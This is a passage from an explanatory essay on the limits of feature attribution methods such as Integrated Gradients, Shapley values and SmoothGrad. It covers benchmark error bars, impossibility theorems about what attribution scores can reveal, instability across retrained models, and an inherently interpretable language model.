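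The study didn't give the methods equal numbers of model calls. SmoothGrad used 50 gradients, Integrated Gradients 100, LIME 1,000 masked images and KernelSHAP about 2,200. SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients in every column with half as many gradients, so extra computation can't explain its lead. Extra calls might explain KernelSHAP's higher share of attribution on the object, since the table doesn't show how KernelSHAP would do with 50 calls or SmoothGrad with 2,200. Musco and Witter did use equal numbers of calls when they compared Shapley estimators, but they tested how accurately each method estimates the same score, not which kind of score is more faithful.

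Neither this study nor the one by Møller and colleagues includes leave-one-out or a random ranking. Leave-one-out would need less than a tenth of KernelSHAP's calls on a vision transformer with 196 patches. It came within a few points of more elaborate methods in deletion tests on language models, and its image version localised about as well as RISE in the pixel-certification study. Without a random ranking, the tables don't show how much of each score a method could get by chance.

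On two tabular datasets, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares the ranking from an attribution with the model's measured sensitivity to each feature. The average rank correlation was 0.63 to 0.71 on house prices and 0.29 to 0.31 on wine quality, where the features are closely correlated. Random scores gave about 0, and this baseline shows that even the weak attributions contained real information.

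Different tests also rank methods differently. Across 14 methods on ViT-B/16, the rank correlation between pointing-game accuracy and the 20% deletion result is only about 0.4. Sarpong and Commey summarise a similar, earlier finding by Tomsett and colleagues that the method that ranks highest on one faithfulness test often ranks last on another. Some of those tests also depended heavily on settings their inventors had not mentioned.

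### Why the results need error bars

Karimzadeh and colleagues tested their outlines with ResNet-50 on 100 photographs from COCO, a collection in which objects are marked. They report two localisation measures. Relevance rank is the share of the top-scoring pixels that lie on the object, counting as many pixels as the object contains. Relevance mass is the share of the positive attribution that lies on the object. Gradient SHAP, one of the comparison methods, averages gradients between the input and randomly chosen reference inputs.

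| Method | Relevance rank (95% interval) | Relevance mass (95% interval) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 0.430 (0.373 to 0.487) | 0.418 (0.361 to 0.476) | 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.432 (0.375 to 0.488) | 0.423 (0.365 to 0.481) | 0.10 |
| Smooth Mask | 0.462 (0.406 to 0.518) | 0.514 (0.443 to 0.585) | 6.1 |
| Extremal Contour | 0.478 (0.427 to 0.530) | 0.602 (0.537 to 0.666) | 8.6 |

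Extremal Contour has the highest average in both columns. Its lead over Integrated Gradients in relevance mass is clear. In relevance rank, its interval overlaps with every other method's, so the difference between 0.478 and 0.430 is less solid than it looks from the averages alone.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equally good. Extremal Contour and Gradient SHAP were tested on the same 100 photographs, and a photograph with a tiny object is probably hard for both. If their results on individual photographs had a correlation of 0.8, the interval for the gap of 0.048 between them would be about 0.01 to 0.08, which excludes zero. If the results were independent, it would be about −0.03 to 0.12. As with features scored from the same random orders, it is better to calculate the difference on each photograph first. *Playing the Network Backward* does this by repeatedly resampling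 the images.

A trained explainer's score also varies between training runs. Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM five more times for ResNet50 with the same settings and got scores between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the 0.607 in their main results. RISE scored 0.568 on that network, and Ra-NEM's lead over it did not reach the study's threshold for statistical significance. Neither did Ra-NEM's lead over Integrated Gradients on the vision transformer.

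Small effects can change sign. Karimzadeh and colleagues report that their method had a positive faithfulness correlation on DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, where most other methods failed. Their main table gives the correlation as 0.045, but their table with intervals gives −0.033, with an interval from −0.118 to 0.051. The intervals of all five methods on that network include zero, so 100 photographs were too few to show whether any method had a positive correlation.

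## What attribution scores provably cannot reveal

Even an exact attribution can lack the information a user wants. Suppose a loan applicant asks whether a higher income would improve the chance of approval. Bilodeau and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024) prove that the applicant cannot reliably infer from a positive Shapley value for income that a higher income would help, or from a value of zero that income makes no difference.

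The theorem applies to every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

### Same score, opposite effects

Take a model with one feature $t$, a reference value of 0 and an input of 1. Model A returns $t$. Model B returns

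$$f(t) = \begin{cases} 3t & \text{if } t \le 0.5 \\ 2 - t & \text{if } t > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

so its output rises to 1.5 at $t = 0.5$, then falls with a slope of −1 and passes through 1 at $t = 1$. Both models return 0 at the reference and 1 at the input. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$, so Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give 1 for both models. But raising the feature above 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. The gradient tells the two models apart, and so do two model calls, at 0.9 and 1.1.

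Models that behave identically near the input can also have different scores. Model C returns $1 - t$ for $t$ up to 0.5 and $t$ above that, so it matches A around the input. But its score is 0 because its output at the reference is 1.

The gradient can mislead too. Model D returns $t - 0.02\sin(100(t-1))$, which is A with small ripples. Its slope at the input is −1, and raising the feature to 1.01 lowers the output slightly, but raising it to 1.1 increases the output to 1.11. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, but how small depends on the model.

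| Model | Integrated Gradients and Shapley value | Gradient | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| D | 1.01 | −1 | 0.89 | 1.11 |

### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that raising the feature raises the output, and the alternative is that it lowers the output. The user sees only the attribution $\phi$ and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability $h(\phi)$. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be all the models for which the null hypothesis is true and $\mathcal{F}_1$ all those for which the alternative is true. Specificity and sensitivity are the user's worst chances of being right in each group:

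$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f))$$

The theorem states that

$$\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1$$

Flipping a coin gives a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each, and always rejecting the null hypothesis gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. No rule based on attribution scores can guarantee a better combination than rules like these, which ignore the scores.

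Models A and B both have a score of 1, so the user must treat them alike. If the user rejects the null hypothesis with probability $q$ after seeing that score, the answer is right for A with probability $1-q$ and for B with probability $q$, and these probabilities always add up to 1.

The full proof constructs such a pair for any two kinds of behaviour near the input. Suppose a model has a slope of −1 between 0.8 and 1.2, returns 1 at the input and has a score of $\phi$. It must return 1.2 at 0.8, and completeness requires it to return $1 - \phi$ at the reference. A straight line between those two points has a slope of $(\phi + 0.2)/0.8$. Slopes of 6.5 and −6 therefore give scores of 5 and −5, respectively, with the same behaviour near the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features, because the other features can have no effect on this one's score.

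The construction needs a class of models that can follow a chosen curve near the input and straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this, but linear models cannot. The feature must also be able to vary around its current value, and the reference must lie outside the range of changes the user asks about, which rules out a black reference for a nearly black pixel.

Leave-one-out doesn't satisfy completeness in general, but the same argument applies to it. The constructed models have no interactions between features, so leave-one-out gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients on these models.

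### How much the worst case matters

The theorem rules out a guarantee across all models in the class, but some scores can still be informative. Suppose the output can never change faster than the feature does. In the one-feature example, a score of 1 then requires the output to rise at the maximum rate all the way from 0 to 1, so lowering the feature slightly must lower the output. The theorem still holds under this limit, because models with a score of 0 can behave in opposite ways.

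Bilodeau and colleagues also examine an average case, using models of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the score and the gradient have opposite signs for at least a quarter of these models. For example, with $n = 2$ and reference values with mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the score is $0.25a - 1$ and the gradient is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

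The proof assumes that the reference values average zero, but the statement omits this condition. If they instead average 0.8, with a mean square of 0.65, the signs disagree for only about 2.5% of the models. The choice of reference therefore strongly affects how often the scores are misleading.

Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from cancer research, where Liu and colleagues (2021) interpreted Shapley values close to zero as evidence that a rule for admitting patients to a trial had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it needs features with more than a few possible values and a trial either applies such a rule or doesn't. But a feature with a score near zero can still have an effect, as the zero score for "bad" in "not bad film" shows.

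### Tests on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the scores on networks trained on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks per dataset from different random seeds and explained 20 test examples for each. They found the correct answers by moving one feature at a time through 20 evenly spaced values, up to 10% of its range in either direction.

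One task was to predict from the scores whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. The other was to predict whether changing the feature made the output vary unusually strongly. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but all five methods were close to guessing on images.

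Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks are simpler, so the gradient stays accurate over larger changes to the input. Another possible reason is that each image question concerned a single pixel, which usually has little effect on the output. For very small changes, rounding left the output unchanged.

The first task also put Shapley values and Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage unrelated to the theorem. It counted higher scores as evidence for raising a feature, whether the feature's value was above or below the reference. For Model A at $t = -1$ with a reference of 0, the score of $t$ is −1 because the output is below its reference value, but raising $t$ still raises the output. The rule can fail even for a linear model. Dividing each score by $x_i - x'_i$ would correct the sign.

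Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its average, possibly because no value in the data lies below the minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their rule for interpreting scores because published applications interpret them the same way. The results are therefore good evidence against that practice, but weaker evidence about how much information the scores contain.

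### Asking the model directly

Answering the applicant's question takes only two model calls, one with the current income and one with the higher income. This works for any model, as long as the user can specify the change. But for Model D, a call at 1.1 would not reveal that the output falls at 1.01.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show how to check a whole range of changes. In the simplest version, the output never rises above 0 if the feature is harmless, and reaches at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in a range of length $\delta$ if it matters. The procedure draws $n$ random values from the range, runs the model on each and reports an effect if any output is above 0. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, it must stay above 0 within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side of the point where it reaches $\varepsilon$. The chance of finding the effect is then

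$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and the procedure never reports an effect for a harmless feature. In the paper's example, $L$ is 1, the range is 0.05 and the effect is 0.01. Each call then has a 40% chance of finding it, so five calls give 92%. If ten features can change together, the chance per call falls to $0.4^{10}$. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 calls give a sensitivity above 90%, though their formula requires about 22,000.

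This formula underestimates the number of calls needed if the output reaches 0.01 only at the end of the range, because half of the interval around that point lies outside the range. The chance per call falls to 20%, so a single feature needs 11 calls to reach 90%. With ten features and an effect in one corner of the range, the number needed rises from 22,000 calls to about 22 million.

A regular grid avoids this problem. With three evenly spaced values per feature, every point in the range is within 0.0084 of a tested value in each feature, which is close enough to detect the effect with certainty. This takes three calls for one feature and $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ for ten.

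Any such guarantee needs a valid value of $L$, which is hard to obtain for a large network. With $L = 100$, the grid would need about 250 calls for one feature and about $10^{24}$ for ten. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any method of this kind, the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case. Direct queries can therefore test a specific change in few calls, but an open-ended search can require too many to be feasible.

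### Equally good models that rely on different features

A direct query answers a question about one model, and retraining on the same data might change the answer. Suppose two columns in a dataset always have the same value, and one model returns $x_1$ while another returns $x_2$. The models make the same prediction for every row, but for the input $(1,1)$ with reference $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and leave-one-out all give $(1,0)$ for the first model and $(0,1)$ for the second.

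Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, turn this into a theorem. They set three requirements for a ranking of features:

- It is faithful if it puts the features in the same order as the model's own scores.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair, without ties.

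Here, stability concerns retraining rather than revealing more features, and completeness has nothing to do with the sum of the scores.

The theorem assumes that for two correlated features $j$ and $k$, one good model gives $j$ the higher score and another gives $k$ the higher score. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say $j$, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. The ranking is then unfaithful to the second model, which gives $k$ the higher score. Putting $k$ first would make the ranking unfaithful to the first model, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

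Caraker and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that real models meet it. Since the assumption already includes disagreement between the models, what matters is how often this happens in practice.

In simulations with two equally important features, their ranking flipped in about half of the comparisons between retrained models at every correlation from 0.5 to 0.99. When one feature had a clearly larger effect, the ranking was stable except at very high correlations. The exact threshold for stability is unclear because two tables disagree. For a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, one gives a flip rate of 48% and the other gives 0%, so the simulations may have used different settings.

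Caraker and colleagues also report instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. These results concern a feature's average importance across a dataset, not the explanation of a single prediction. Explanations of single predictions can be more stable, although Caraker and colleagues argue that they must be at least as unstable on average. Suppose feature 1 always matters most for half of the people and feature 2 for the other half. The two features' average importance could be almost equal, so tiny differences between models would keep reversing their overall ranking, even though the ranking for each person never changed.

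This theorem is separate from the one by Bilodeau and colleagues. Caraker and colleagues wrongly summarise that earlier result as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated Gradients has both properties.

### Averaging over retrained models

The remedy Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, gives up on ranking every pair. It trains $M$ models from different random seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP score in every model and takes the mean across the models:

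$$\bar\phi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \phi_j(f_m)$$

If two features are interchangeable, their means should be about equal. They will rarely be exactly equal, so we also need a rule for declaring a tie. Let $s_{jk}$ be the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores across the models. Caraker and colleagues treat the order as unreliable when

$$\frac{|\bar\phi_j - \bar\phi_k|}{s_{jk}/\sqrt{M}} < 1.96$$

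Suppose we train 25 models on the two identical columns, and 13 use only the first column while 12 use only the second. The means are 0.52 and 0.48, and the left side of the test is about 0.2, so we report a tie. If each model is equally likely to use either column, we would still wrongly report a difference for about 4% of such groups of 25 models. Features can also tie because we trained too few models to detect a difference in their importance.

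On simulated data with ten features, the order of the two features in a correlated pair flipped 16 to 19% of the time with one model and 3 to 4% of the time with the average of 25 models. Resampling the SHAP calculation for a single model did not change how often this happened.

The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. If $\Delta$ is the true difference between their average scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models, keeping the flip rate at 5% takes about

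$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. For the closest pair in a breast cancer dataset, this gives about 120. With 25 models, the order of that pair still flipped 29.8% of the time, so the paper's general claim that 25 models reduce flips below 1% is too strong.

Almost no one can train 25 large language models, though training 25 small decision-tree models may take only minutes. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five models and adding more only for close pairs, which they estimate would take about 12 models on average. DASH also discards the order of the tied features in the model actually in use.

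### Explaining only the deployed model

Someone who wants to know why a particular model made a decision can argue that other models are irrelevant. The theorem then no longer applies, because each model can have its own faithful ranking without contradiction. If the deployed model returns $x_1$, the attribution $(1,0)$ correctly describes it. The DASH average of roughly $(0.5, 0.5)$ would suggest that $x_2$ matters too, although changing $x_2$ alone has no effect on this model's output.

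Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender that must explain why it refused an applicant. Income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated, so income might rank first after one training run and the debt ratio after another. They recommend naming both as joint reasons. But the lender has to explain a decision made by one model. If that model ignored the debt ratio, an applicant who paid off debts would not improve their chances with it.

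Caraker and colleagues themselves distinguish the two purposes. For debugging a deployed model, they advise reporting that model's own scores with a warning about instability. They also claim that two auditors who examine models trained from different seeds may reach opposite conclusions about whether the models rely on a proxy for race or sex, which makes the audit a coin flip. But both auditors could be right, since they examined different models.

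Retraining is still useful when someone draws a wider conclusion. The models that return $x_1$ and $x_2$ treat every person in the data identically, so their decisions on those people can't justify an audit that approves one model and rejects the other. The scores of one model also aren't enough evidence to claim that income predicts default better than debt does. For a question about a single prediction, we can average the signed scores from several models in the same way, as long as we say that the result describes the training procedure rather than the deployed model.

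### Models trained to be interpretable

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) argues that developers should prepare a model for attribution during training. An ordinary model is trained only to predict, so nothing ensures that its output on a masked input means anything, or that its internal representations divide into parts people can understand. A post-hoc method therefore looks for structure that may not exist.

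Madsen and colleagues, who work at the developer Guide Labs, call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. The scores must predict the effect of a specified set of changes to within a tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat\Delta \ell| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the output logit and $\hat\Delta\ell$ is the change the scores predict. The model must also have encountered such changes in training. Their definition of an inherently interpretable model adds that the attributed parts take part in the computation, that their labels are accurate, and that they account for a stated share of the prediction.

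Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and learns by restoring text with randomly masked tokens. Masking a token at explanation time therefore gives the model a kind of input it already knows, which addresses the main cause of missingness bias. Before the final output, an additional module splits the model's internal representation into contributions from labelled concepts, such as a topic or a writing style. The logit of an output token $y$ is

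$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept explains. Removing a contribution from this sum changes the logit by exactly that amount. At this step, the model is like the additive models for which attribution is straightforward.

The guarantee doesn't extend to the network that computes the concepts, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, so its score would be numerically correct but its label would be misleading. The scores for input tokens come from masking one token at a time, so they don't predict the effect of masking several.

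This approach also doesn't remove variation between training runs. Madsen and colleagues respond by using the same list of concepts and the same masking method for every run. This makes the explanations easier to compare, but two models could still get different scores. For example, the model that returns $x_1$ and the model that returns $x_2$ would have opposite attributions even if both had trained on masked inputs.

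Making the model interpretable appears to reduce performance only modestly, according to the developer's own measurements. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability, because the models differ in many other ways. Better evidence comes from experiments comparing models trained with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computation. Madsen and colleagues report that the module reduced performance slightly and that the reduction didn't grow with scale. Preparing the training data took considerable work, including building a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens with over 33,000 concepts.

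Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc methods are useful and that each "can in principle succeed", but they object that ordinary training doesn't guarantee the conditions these methods need. Fine-tuning an existing model on masked inputs can provide some of those conditions, but the guarantees are weaker than with training from the start, and the result is a different model. Even Steerling-8B uses leave-one-out to score input tokens, with a mask the model has learned to handle.
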